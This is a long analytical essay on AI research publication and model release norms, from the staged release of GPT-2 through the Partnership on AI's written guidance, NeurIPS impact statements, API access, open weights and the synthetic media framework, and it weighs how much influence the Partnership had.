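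His opinion of GPT-2 had not changed much. He was persuaded by the thought that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He wanted the field to stop penalising people who delay a release out of caution, even when their worry turns out to be wrong. In the two-developer example, this would raise the payoff of 2 that a developer gets for delaying alone.

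Leahy's sacrifice was smaller than it first looked. OpenAI helped him test his model, which was far weaker than GPT-2. On a test of predicting words in stories, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. In the *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought its faults would be easy to fix and that another developer could use it as a shortcut. He agreed with a reader who called his decision symbolic, but he had still changed his plan and explained why in public.

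Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice. After OpenAI's August release but before November, they and two colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that if two beginners could do it, many others could too, and that defenders needed large models to recognise the text such models generate. They had tried several times to reach the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions, without success. There's no sign that they were asking for advice on whether to publish, so this isn't directly comparable to Leahy's hour on the telephone.

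The Brown group adapted code from Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built. In May, Grover's developers had followed an approach like OpenAI's and kept their largest versions private, but their code still helped someone else train a similar model. A release norm has to be clear about whether it covers code, trained models or both, because releasing one can undo the restriction on the other.

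Hugging Face, which makes software for language models, published a conversational demo built on GPT-2 in May but decided not to release a large version. In August AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that as of its August announcement nobody had published a full-size model. Several organisations that could have released one had held back for about six months. OpenAI thought this showed that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

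Some of these groups may have had other reasons. A company might keep a large model private because it hopes to sell it or because it is expensive to run. OpenAI also did not name most of the groups it had spoken to. The clearest evidence of a norm is that Hugging Face and Grover's developers publicly cited possible harm to explain their choices, but the norm lasted only until the Brown group disagreed with it.

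### The argument over withholding the model

Looking back at 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, described widespread criticism of the staged release from machine-learning researchers and a largely positive response from people who worked on AI policy. Many of the policy specialists liked the attempt to start a norm even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. The critics were often considering a different question, whether this particular model warranted a staged release.

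Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that OpenAI had let a small number of journalists use the full model before it published the research, and headlines about AI too dangerous to release soon followed. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it had never claimed certainty and had announced a policy of this kind in its charter. Both sides may have been right about the motives, because a company can worry about misuse and also enjoy the attention. OpenAI eventually released every version for free, so the delay did not cost it sales. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do when waiting means losing customers.

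The most practical complaint was that other researchers could not fully check OpenAI's results without the trained model, the training code or the data, as VentureBeat reported that February. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain dangerous technologies, and that withholding GPT-2 would slow later research without making anyone safer. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

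OpenAI addressed part of this complaint through the smaller models, the sample outputs and the partnerships. But outside researchers could not use sample text to test how the model responded to new questions, and only four institutions had become partners by August. The partnerships also let OpenAI decide who could examine its claims. The strength of the reaction suggests that any publication norm would be hard to establish in a field that expects openness. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, described the existing scientific field as an insecure basis for new ways of governing research.

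Another objection was that a delay achieves nothing if others can build the same model. OpenAI knew that they could, but replied that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could publish one at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training a copy in one month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that after mistakes, and that it would take at least a couple of months for anyone to succeed. This was a good forecast. The Brown group valued its computing, which Google provided, at about the same sum, and its copy appeared roughly six months after OpenAI's announcement.

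Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard wrote that he didn't know. He valued the warning time, and compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack, in which hackers exploit a flaw before anyone can fix it. But he thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government spending about $100,000 on disinformation, and such a government could afford its own copy. OpenAI's policy shut out small organisations, including many that might have built defences.

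His point about governments seems stronger than the general claim that replication makes delay useless. Spammers and casual troublemakers are also a threat, and they are less likely to spend months building a model when they could wait for a free one. A delay can hold them off for a while even if it does nothing about a well-funded state. But OpenAI's monitoring suggests that few spammers or troublemakers were trying very hard, which limits how much the delay can have helped in this case.

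### How much of this was the Partnership's doing

The Partnership passes the first of the four tests, which requires only that a body convened discussion. Besides the dinner and the working group's exercise, it began a research collaboration with OpenAI in June on the questions scientists might ask before publishing. That collaboration led to the Partnership's 2021 white paper. All this happened after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, so it cannot have caused that decision.

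The dinner could have affected OpenAI's later release decisions. OpenAI first described a staged release between February and May, and in that period guests at the dinner had talked about treating non-publication as a temporary delay and using the time to prepare, which is close to the reasoning behind OpenAI's plan. But Howard had made much the same argument in February, and it was already familiar from computer security. When OpenAI listed the factors behind its May release, it included advice from "stakeholders and experts" without naming the Partnership. Someone at the dinner may have influenced the plan, but OpenAI's announcements and the Partnership's summary contain no participant's account of it.

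There is little evidence of citation, the second test. OpenAI mentioned the dinner and the collaboration in its August update, and the collaboration again in November, as part of its own efforts to promote discussion. The Partnership had not yet written any guidance that a company could quote in a policy.

The Partnership has a somewhat better claim on the third test, which requires a company to adopt a practice and credit the body. Solaiman and colleagues reported that members of the Partnership were trying out processes from its work on publication norms, citing the software company Salesforce's release of a language model called CTRL and the Deepfake Detection Challenge. But the credit comes from OpenAI, which was running the project with the Partnership. A statement from Salesforce about what it did differently would be much stronger evidence. The deepfake contest, which Lyons later cited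 in the Partnership's defence, is no better as evidence here. OpenAI also said that Hugging Face and Grover's developers had adopted an approach similar to its own, which would be influence by OpenAI's example.

Only Leahy's case comes close to passing the fourth test. He had a public plan with a date, changed the plan, and named the people and the argument that persuaded him. Those people worked at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they reached him because he had announced his intentions and invited objections. He was also a student with no investors or customers, and two conversations would not persuade most companies to give up a launch.

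OpenAI wrote in August that it had difficulty talking with groups that had replicated GPT-2 because the talks involved proprietary systems, it often did not know whom to contact, and there was no established process for organisations to discuss unreleased research. A forum of AI companies could have helped with all of this by keeping a list of contacts and agreeing in advance on what its members would keep confidential. The Partnership had the members to do this, but OpenAI described having to arrange these conversations itself.

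## 2020–2022: Written publication norms and the move to API access

After the dinner in March 2019, the Partnership on AI spent about two years developing written advice from the discussion about withholding research. Its staff consulted small groups of researchers, studied how other fields handle dangerous results, and held public meetings. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) came out of two of these meetings, which the institute and the Partnership co-hosted on 13 and 20 May 2020. It recommended tools to help researchers decide what to publish, a network of peers they could consult, and changes to peer review, in which other experts judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it.

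The people at these meetings had no shared norm for the Partnership to write down. According to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the white paper that concluded the project, some researchers thought the social effects of their work were not part of their job. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many agreed that AI should benefit people but strongly disagreed about how to balance openness against possible harm. The Partnership decided that research was moving too fast to wait for agreement, so its recommendations proposed a new norm.

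### Comparisons with computer security and biology

A researcher who develops a new way to fake video has no single company to warn, as they would with a software flaw. The Partnership on AI considered whether researchers could instead warn people who work on detecting fakes. But anyone can claim to do that work, and checking the claims would take effort and lead to accusations of gatekeeping. Researchers might also have to reveal that the method exists to find the right people to warn.

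The Partnership suggested that AI research could have risk levels, each with a different approach to publication, much as the US Centers for Disease Control sorts laboratory work into biosafety levels with their own precautions. The white paper listed features that might put a project at a higher level, such as making an activity vastly easier to scale up or allowing a machine to impersonate people.

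The white paper also encouraged AI researchers to consider an equivalent of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on American biological research that others could misuse. The United States created that board after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped the AI field would not wait for a similar shock.

The board's record was mixed. It recommended removing parts of some research on avian flu, then reversed itself after the scientists revised their manuscript, so nobody found out whether the scientists would have followed the original advice. In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared it could help someone bring back smallpox. Biologists had far more formal processes for these decisions than AI researchers did, and they still disagreed about what to publish.

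### The release options

The Partnership's project page offered researchers five ways to time a release:

| Option | When the work comes out |
|---|---|
| Delayed | When the researcher is satisfied that protections are in place |
| Staged | In steps, with less capable versions first |
| Triggered by an event | When something outside changes, for example when another group is close to publishing similar work |
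| Timed | On a date announced in advance |
| Periodically reviewed | Undecided, but the researcher announces a date for reconsidering |

A researcher could combine these with limits on who receives the work and which parts. A paper might appear without its training data, or trusted academics might receive a model that the public does not. The researcher could also offer a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model without giving them a copy. As at the dinner, the aim was to gain time rather than to stop misuse permanently.

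Timed release is the easiest of the five to turn into a norm, because outsiders can check whether the researcher published by the promised date. A researcher who instead promises to publish once protections are in place decides what counts as protection, and so can delay indefinitely without breaking the promise.

The Partnership also suggested a way for scientists to delay publishing a paper without losing credit to someone who publishes first. They could first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper that does not reveal its contents. When the full paper appears, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the paper existed on the earlier date. This would be little help to a company that is losing customers to a faster rival.

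Another idea was for a body such as the Partnership to coordinate a pool of experts who would advise on difficult releases under strict confidentiality agreements. OpenAI had lacked something very similar in 2019, when it struggled to talk to other groups about unreleased models. In the white paper, the idea became a suggested database of reviewers and advisers, listed under further work.

### The six recommendations of May 2021

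The Partnership published the white paper on 6 May 2021. Rosie Campbell, a member of its staff, led the writing, with contributions from people at Google, ServiceNow, universities and non-profits. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was among those who gave feedback. As with the criminal justice report, the Partnership attached a statement that the paper did not represent the views of any member.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What it involves |
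|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Disclose more in papers | Report the contribution and motivation, the possible consequences, and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hold seminars, and ask colleagues and managers what they foresee |
| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier | Raise them while a project is still an idea and easy to change |
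| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who identify harms | Make it safe to point out a problem with the team's own work |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Expand peer review | Judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Review risky papers separately | Ask experts from several disciplines whether to redact, stage or restrict the work |

Disclosing computing power was meant to serve safety by helping readers estimate how much a model would cost to copy, and therefore who could afford to misuse the method. The amount of discussion was meant to match the size of the advance, so a minor improvement might need only a sentence citing someone else's analysis. The Partnership admitted that this gave authors a reason to understate what they had achieved.

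Separating the last two recommendations guards against another bad incentive. If reviewers rejected papers for the dangers they described, authors would stop describing them. Under the Partnership's scheme, ordinary reviewers would reward frank discussion, and a separate group would decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish in full.

It is hard to tell who adopted these recommendations because of the white paper, since some of the practices were already in use. The Partnership noted that some companies already had internal reviews but rarely published the details. A large AI conference had introduced social impact statements and a separate ethics review in 2020. A company or conference that followed the advice in 2022 might have been continuing what it already did. The third test of influence would be met only if the company or conference credited the white paper with a change.

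None of the six recommendations covered when a company should launch a product. The Partnership acknowledged that the line between publishing AI research and deploying a product is often unclear, and said that deployment needed much more work. It took up that work in its 2023 guidance.

### What NeurIPS required, and what authors wrote

In early 2020 the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI research, announced that every paper must discuss the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. Michael Littman, its communications chair, said that norms for these statements were "not yet well established" and would take shape over several years, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto predicted that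 the rule would trivialise important issues. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute thought it would make researchers more reflective.

The rule was mild. In its guidance for authors, NeurIPS (2020) put the statement outside the eight-page limit and let researchers doing very theoretical work write that it did not apply. Reviewers had to check that the statement was adequate, but they could not reject a paper solely because of it. A paper that raised ethical concerns could go to a separate group of reviewers and be rejected on ethical grounds. Thirteen papers received these ethics reviews. The blog Computational Complexity (2021) reported that four were rejected and seven were accepted on conditions. The conference had received more than 9,400 submissions, so the ethics reviewers saw roughly one paper in 700.

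*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10 per cent of papers opted out, most often in theory (25 per cent) and optimisation (24 per cent), and rarely in applied work (2 per cent). Three-quarters of the theory papers attempted a statement even though the guidance had made it easy for them to opt out.

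Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors emphasised positive effects. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They called this a crude measure because it misses, for example, a medical use that an author mentions without praising. At least one synonym of "negative" appeared in 80 per cent of statements, so most authors didn't ignore harm altogether. They also cite another team's close reading of 300 statements, which found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any.

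The name may explain part of the imbalance. American science funders use "broader impacts" to mean a project's benefits, and according to the Partnership's white paper, some authors thought the conference was asking for the same thing. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the rule with those funding requirements and with the review boards that protect people who take part in experiments. Those boards can stop a study, whereas NeurIPS required authors to write a statement but set no standard for its quality.

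*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers. More than 75 per cent of those who had submitted papers believed reviewers ignored the broader impact statements, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. But 16 per cent sought outside help, and some supporters of the rule said thinking through the broader impact was the most valuable part. The sample is small, and people who cared about the rule, for or against, were probably more likely to answer.

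For 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) presented it as a way to give authors more guidance and more flexibility. In one item, authors stated whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" without being rejected for it. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for other material. The ethics reviews continued, and NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year.

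The checklist named harm, which removed the confusion about benefits. It also made harm harder to discuss thoroughly, because each paragraph on misuse now took space from the results. The 2020 rule had at least produced some written response in nine papers out of ten, and one year was too short to tell whether better guidance would have improved the quality.

### The Partnership followed the conference

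The Partnership doesn't appear to have originated the NeurIPS rule. Brent Hecht and colleagues had called for this kind of change to peer review in 2018, before the Partnership's dinner. The official NeurIPS guidance on writing the statements referred authors to Hecht's work and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, but did not mention the Partnership. The Partnership's project page described the rule as recently announced by NeurIPS, and the Montreal institute's report treated it as already in place.

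The Partnership had a somewhat stronger claim to have influenced the 2021 revision. Campbell and organisers from Oxford, Microsoft and other institutions held a workshop at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, which invited papers on the strengths and limits of the impact statement. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 conference, said they had listened to the views presented at the workshop. They also drew on a survey of authors, the practices of other conferences, and conversations with researchers. The chairs announced the checklist on 26 March 2021, about six weeks before the white paper, which welcomed it as a positive step.

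The Partnership had more to show for this than for GPT-2. It helped hold a discussion that the people in charge of a rule said they had used when they changed it. But the rule concerned what scientists write in papers. OpenAI's report on GPT-3 was one of the papers that followed it most fully, and OpenAI was already selling access to the model.

### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, had 175 billion parameters in its largest version, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The paper describing it won one of the best paper awards at NeurIPS 2020. Its impact statement, which the conference required, was the longest among all 1,898 papers at 4,337 words, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

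In June 2020 OpenAI started offering GPT-3 through an API. Because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, the company can charge for each request, limit how many each customer sends, look for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. It could do none of this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. An API therefore solved the main weakness of staged release, which is that no stage can be undone.

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for the choice. It said that sales would help pay for its research, that most smaller organisations could not easily run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. The deal showed that OpenAI was willing to share the underlying technology with a large investor on commercial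 terms, but it doesn't prove that the safety reasons were insincere, because Microsoft was also better able than most to keep a model secure.

API access makes it harder for outside researchers to check a company's claims about safety, because they can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters or training data unless the developer provides them. Outsiders can still uncover some details that the developer keeps secret. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 versions on offer by testing them through the API.

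### Competing approaches in 2022

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint practices for deploying them. They advised developers to prohibit harmful uses and enforce the ban, to reduce unintended harm such as biased output, and to work with people outside the company. They did this without the Partnership, although its founders had wanted this kind of agreement among rivals.

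The practices suited Cohere, OpenAI and AI21, the companies that wrote them, because all three already ran their models on servers they controlled. A developer needs that control to enforce usage rules by limiting requests, filtering output and reviewing customers' applications. Publishing a norm that describes existing practice can still help newcomers and make it embarrassing to drop a safeguard later, but it does not show that any of the three companies changed what it did.

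A few weeks earlier, Stanford researchers had called for community norms on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. They proposed a review board to help decide how developers should give researchers access. Their 2022 call, a year after the Partnership's white paper, suggests that informed people did not think the white paper had settled the matter.

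Unlike the API companies, the start-up Stability AI planned to publish the weights, or parameters, of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after a period of hosted access. The weights leaked 12 days into that period, and the company published them in August 2022. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model privately and remove its safety filter.

The leak showed a practical problem with staged release. The time between stages is useful only if the developer can keep the next version secret, which is harder when many testers have the model. The official release mattered more for the prospects of a norm, because Stability AI had always intended to give the model away. The three API companies could not expel it from any group, and it had little reason to follow rules designed for a different business model.

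### Solaiman's gradient of release

Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2's release before moving to Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the choices of the previous five years on a scale from closed to open:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or read about the system | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
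| Gradual or staged | Get more access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Connect their own software to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model themselves, without all its components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain the model, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Much of the argument over GPT-2 was confused because people treated release as a choice between open and closed. The scale corrects this by including levels in between. Moving towards the open end makes outside research and audits easier but makes misuse harder to control. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe a degree of access. Stable Diffusion, for example, went from hosted to downloadable within weeks.

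Solaiman plotted well-known models by how their developers first released them, without claiming that the list was complete. Language models became more closed after GPT-2, especially the larger ones from large companies. Those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open. Google and DeepMind most often kept their systems fully closed, while OpenAI most often allowed restricted access. The most open systems generally came from smaller organisations founded on a belief in openness.

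She also wrote that discussions of safe release had "no standards body or default convener". She credited both the Partnership's publication norms project and the Stanford call with making space for discussion, and she had worked on the GPT-2 release while OpenAI and the Partnership were collaborating. Because she knew the Partnership's work, her remark is good evidence that, more than six years after its founding, it had not become the place where developers settled these questions.

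### Caution and commercial interest

A company that keeps its model behind an API may be following a norm of caution, protecting its product, or both. The Partnership had warned on its project page that a company could use responsible publication as an excuse to protect intellectual property, and it acknowledged in the white paper that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 offer a rough comparison. OpenAI had no product to sell when it withheld GPT-2, and it published every version within nine months. It sold access to GPT-3 and didn't publish the weights. GPT-3 was more capable, so greater danger might explain some of the difference. But when OpenAI wanted more people to use DALL·E 2, its image generator, it moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. That widened the range of uses OpenAI could charge for and kept the model on its own servers.

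Revenue from access cannot explain every closed model. While Google kept Imagen fully closed and DeepMind did the same with Gopher, neither company earned anything from selling access to them. They may have worried about misuse, embarrassing outputs, or helping competitors. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for withholding the materials needed to copy a model, and a company can have several of these reasons at once.

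AI researchers also did not agree that restriction was right. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of natural language processing researchers thought that professionals should be responsible for misuse of a system they had released. EleutherAI, BigScience and Stability AI defended openness on principle, and Meta published a large language model too. These releases look more like the work of organisations that had never accepted a general norm of restricted access than like breaches of one.

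Caution probably influenced the controls that OpenAI built into its API, since the company had worried publicly about misuse before it had anything to sell. Commercial interest better explains why the restriction lasted and why other companies with similar businesses adopted it. In the two-developer example, a company gives up money when it delays. An API let a company earn money while keeping its weights private, so keeping them private no longer required much restraint. The harder choice was when to make a new model available at all, and neither the white paper nor the joint practices included advice to wait if a rival was about to launch.

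## 2023–2026: The Partnership's guidance on model deployment and synthetic media

In 2022 the Partnership on AI's committee on safety-critical AI began to consider how developers should release finished products, a question the 2021 white paper had left open. Drafting began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. On 24 October, the Partnership on AI (2023) published the resulting guidance in London for comment, about a week before the British government's summit on AI safety.

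The working group had 15 members. Eight worked for AI developers (Apple, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research and policy organisations, and two for the Partnership. People from more than 40 institutions took part at some stage. The Partnership again stated that the text did not represent the views of contributors or their employers. Still, the guidance was more likely to have influence than most outside advice, because staff of the companies that would have to follow it had helped write it.

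### How the guidance sorts models

In the interactive version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer chooses a type of model and a type of release. A specialised model does one narrow job, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators, voice-cloning models and some scientific models. A frontier model goes well beyond the current state of the art. The developer may release the weights, offer restricted access through an API or website, keep the model inside the company, or release it as a research demonstration.

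The website then returns a list of guidelines. Each has baseline practices, recommended practices that go further, or both. The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 possible guidelines, and more of them apply as models become more capable and easier to obtain:

| Type of model | Type of release | Guidelines that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Open weights | 10 |
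| Advanced | Research | 10 |
| Advanced | Open weights | 19 |
| Frontier | Restricted access | 22 |
| Frontier | Open weights | No list, only advice to begin with restricted access |

The developer of an advanced open model has to test it internally, let outside researchers test it, commission attacks on its safeguards, publish its main ingredients, and give instructions to people who build on it. Three guidelines apply to a frontier model with restricted access but not to an advanced open one. They cover developing and releasing the model in small steps, disclosing severe risks to the labour market, and writing a "pre-systems card".

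The pre-systems card comes closest to the decision to train a model. In it, the developer sets out the planned training data, tests and safety evaluations before research begins. The Partnership also recommended a review of the card by independent experts and a safety case, which is a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop. If rivals published such cards, each would learn about the others' plans early enough to react, which would help with the detection problem in the two-developer example. But the Partnership noted that baseline practices for this kind of disclosure were still emerging.

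The practices are also hard to check because they contain few numbers. Developers should give outside evaluators "sufficient" access, computing power and time, but the developer decides how much is sufficient. Developers should also have a process for deciding when not to release a model, but the Partnership did not name a test result that should stop a release. A company could follow every baseline practice and still launch on its planned date, as long as it judged that it had dealt with the risks it found.

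### A frontier model with open weights

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model far more capable than any other can select "frontier" and "open access" on the Partnership on AI's website to get guidance. The Partnership recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in how they manage the risks, because nobody has tested the new capabilities enough in real use. Open release may become acceptable later if the developer demonstrates adequate safeguards.

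Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) described the guidance as recommending against open release of the most capable models. This slightly overstates the Partnership's wording, which sets out an order of steps and allows open release as a possible last step. Still, the guidance was the most specific advice the Partnership had given on a frontier decision, and following it would have harmed a company whose strategy depends on open weights.

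The Partnership kept the advice through later revisions. In July 2024, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang repeated it in a note, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, but also wrote that thresholds of risk that might weigh against open release were "not yet articulated". In November 2024 the Partnership published three checklists, described in its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, for frontier models with restricted access, advanced models with open weights, and frontier models that a company uses only inside its own products. None covers a frontier model with open weights. In July 2026 the website still carried the original two paragraphs.

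A developer that ignores the advice therefore has no list of practices written for its situation. It could follow the 19 guidelines for advanced open models, but those leave out the pre-systems card and the gradual approach to development.

The bigger weakness is the definition of a frontier model. The website lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama as advanced rather than frontier models, although GPT-4 was among the most capable models in existence when the guidance appeared. One question for identifying a frontier model is whether it is significantly more capable than the current state of the art. A developer that stays a little behind the leaders can answer no however capable its models become.

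This makes some sense for unknown risks, since people have more experience with the second model with a given ability than with the first. It makes less sense for misuse. If the first model that can help someone build a biological weapon is available only through a monitored API, the first open model with the same ability creates a new danger. Yet the website lists the potential to facilitate chemical, biological or cyber attacks as a sign of an advanced model, a category the Partnership allows to be released openly.

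Another question, by contrast, asks whether the provider lets the model act in the real world, and the website's wording suggests that a single yes is enough to classify a model as frontier. Read literally, that would include an ordinary assistant that can book a flight. The restricted-access checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) relaxed the rule, so that a model "could" count as frontier if it met "at least some" of the criteria. Under either version, the developer classifies its own model and the Partnership does not check the answer.

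### Meta's releases

Meta is a good test case for the guidance. It joined the Partnership as a founding member, when it was still called Facebook, and had an employee in the working group. Its vice president for AI research, Joelle Pineau, was vice chair of the Partnership's board. Meta also had the most to lose of any large member from advice against open weights.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked them online within about a week, as had happened with Stable Diffusion the year before. That July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and most commercial uses. The Partnership's working group was meeting that summer, but the Partnership did not publish the guidance until October, so it cannot explain either release.

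Pineau praised the guidance when it came out as "one of the most comprehensive, nuanced and inclusive frameworks" for an open approach to AI. She said the Partnership's leadership had been invaluable as companies like Meta worked out how best to handle open and closed releases. This comes close to crediting the Partnership with influence, but she did not name a release that Meta had changed, and she was both a Meta executive and a member of the Partnership's board.

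Meta released the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024. The Partnership's guidance gave it no reason to withhold them, because the Partnership had already classed Llama as an advanced model. The advice to restrict access would have applied only if Meta had considered its own model a frontier one. The guidance could still have changed how Meta tested and documented its models. The checklist for open models in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) cites Llama Guard, a free model that developers can use to filter risky outputs, as an example of good practice. Meta had announced Llama Guard in December 2023, two months after the guidance called for help to downstream developers, but the Partnership did not claim to have prompted it. Meta also had its own reason to provide such tools, because they make Llama more attractive to build on.

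The guidance therefore passes the first test of influence, because it brought Meta and its rivals together to discuss release. Pineau's endorsement is some evidence for the second, although it appeared on the Partnership's website and not in a Meta policy. The guidance would pass the fourth only if it had led Meta to hold back or stage the release of a model it had planned to publish. Neither her endorsement nor the Partnership's 2024 publications on open models describe such a case.

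### From the release decision to everyone downstream

On 11 April 2024 the Partnership and GitHub, a website for sharing code, brought 50 experts together to discuss open models. *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, the Partnership's account of the meeting, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that developers released 149 new foundation models in 2023 and that 65.7 per cent of them were open, up from 33.3 per cent in 2021. The workshop's central question was how to reduce harm from open models without making them less accessible. The participants therefore assumed that developers would publish weights, and looked for other ways to reduce harm.

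Srikumar and colleagues turned the discussion into 15 measures and assigned each to the organisations best placed to carry it out. To curb sexual images of real people made without their consent, for example, a model's developer can remove harmful pictures from the training data, and a company that adapts the model can add filters. A website that hosts models can take down versions built to make such images. App makers can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit how far they spread.

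This is sensible when so many parties can contribute to a harm, especially when the original developer cannot recall its model. But each organisation can also assume that another will deal with the problem. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged this danger, and were frank that several measures are weak. Usually only the owner of a model can enforce its licence, and a strict licence may drive people towards models with fewer restrictions. Others can also remove an open model's safety features by retraining it. That undermines a baseline practice of the original guidance, which was to give open models safety features that are hard to remove.

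Their paper also recommended staged release for models with large advances in capability, beginning with trusted partners, then researchers, then the public. OpenAI had taken this approach with GPT-2 five years earlier, and the paper said people were still debating which models it should apply to. The paper thanks experts from Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and GitHub, among others. It names nobody from Meta, but the list is incomplete, so Meta may still have taken part.

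The Partnership had also promised in 2023 to form a group of developers that would publish yearly examples of how they applied the guidance. In July 2026 its website still described the group in the future tense.

### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership had more success in getting companies to report on synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, audio and video. It launched its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media in February 2023 after four years of work with more than 100 contributors, according to its interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* The framework covers consent, harmful uses, and how to tell people that AI made something. It gives separate advice to companies that build the tools, people who create content with them, and platforms that distribute that content.

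Disclosure can be direct, such as a label viewers see, or indirect, such as a watermark or hidden data that software can read. A company that builds an image generator can add the hidden data, and a social network can then read it and show a label. The two companies do not need to share secrets about their models.

The framework eventually had 18 supporting organisations, among them Adobe, the BBC and the dating app Bumble. The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* required supporters to take part in its discussions and contribute a case study each year, but stated that it would not audit or certify them. It published the first 11 cases in March 2024, along with an analysis, the Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024). Some of the companies' cases covered products that many people already used:

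| Organisation | What its case study describes |
|---|---|
| Adobe | How it designed its image generator, Firefly, with transparency and disclosure |
| OpenAI | Building disclosure into every image from DALL·E |
| TikTok | New policies on labelling AI-generated content |
| Synthesia | Expanding content moderation for its AI video service |
| Respeecher | Preventing misuse of its voice-cloning technology |
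| Microsoft and LinkedIn | Giving LinkedIn users detailed context about media |

The first five come from the Partnership on AI's announcement of the initial cases, *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*. The last comes from its *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*. Two of the first 11 cases were analyses by the human rights group WITNESS and the Partnership itself, so they did not concern changes to a company's product.

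These cases are better evidence than the Partnership had offered in 2020, because they name the companies and concern those companies' own products. But each supporter wrote about itself and knew from the start that it would have to submit something. A company that had already planned to label its images could describe that plan in its case study. The cases therefore come close to meeting the third test, but they do not show that the framework caused the changes.

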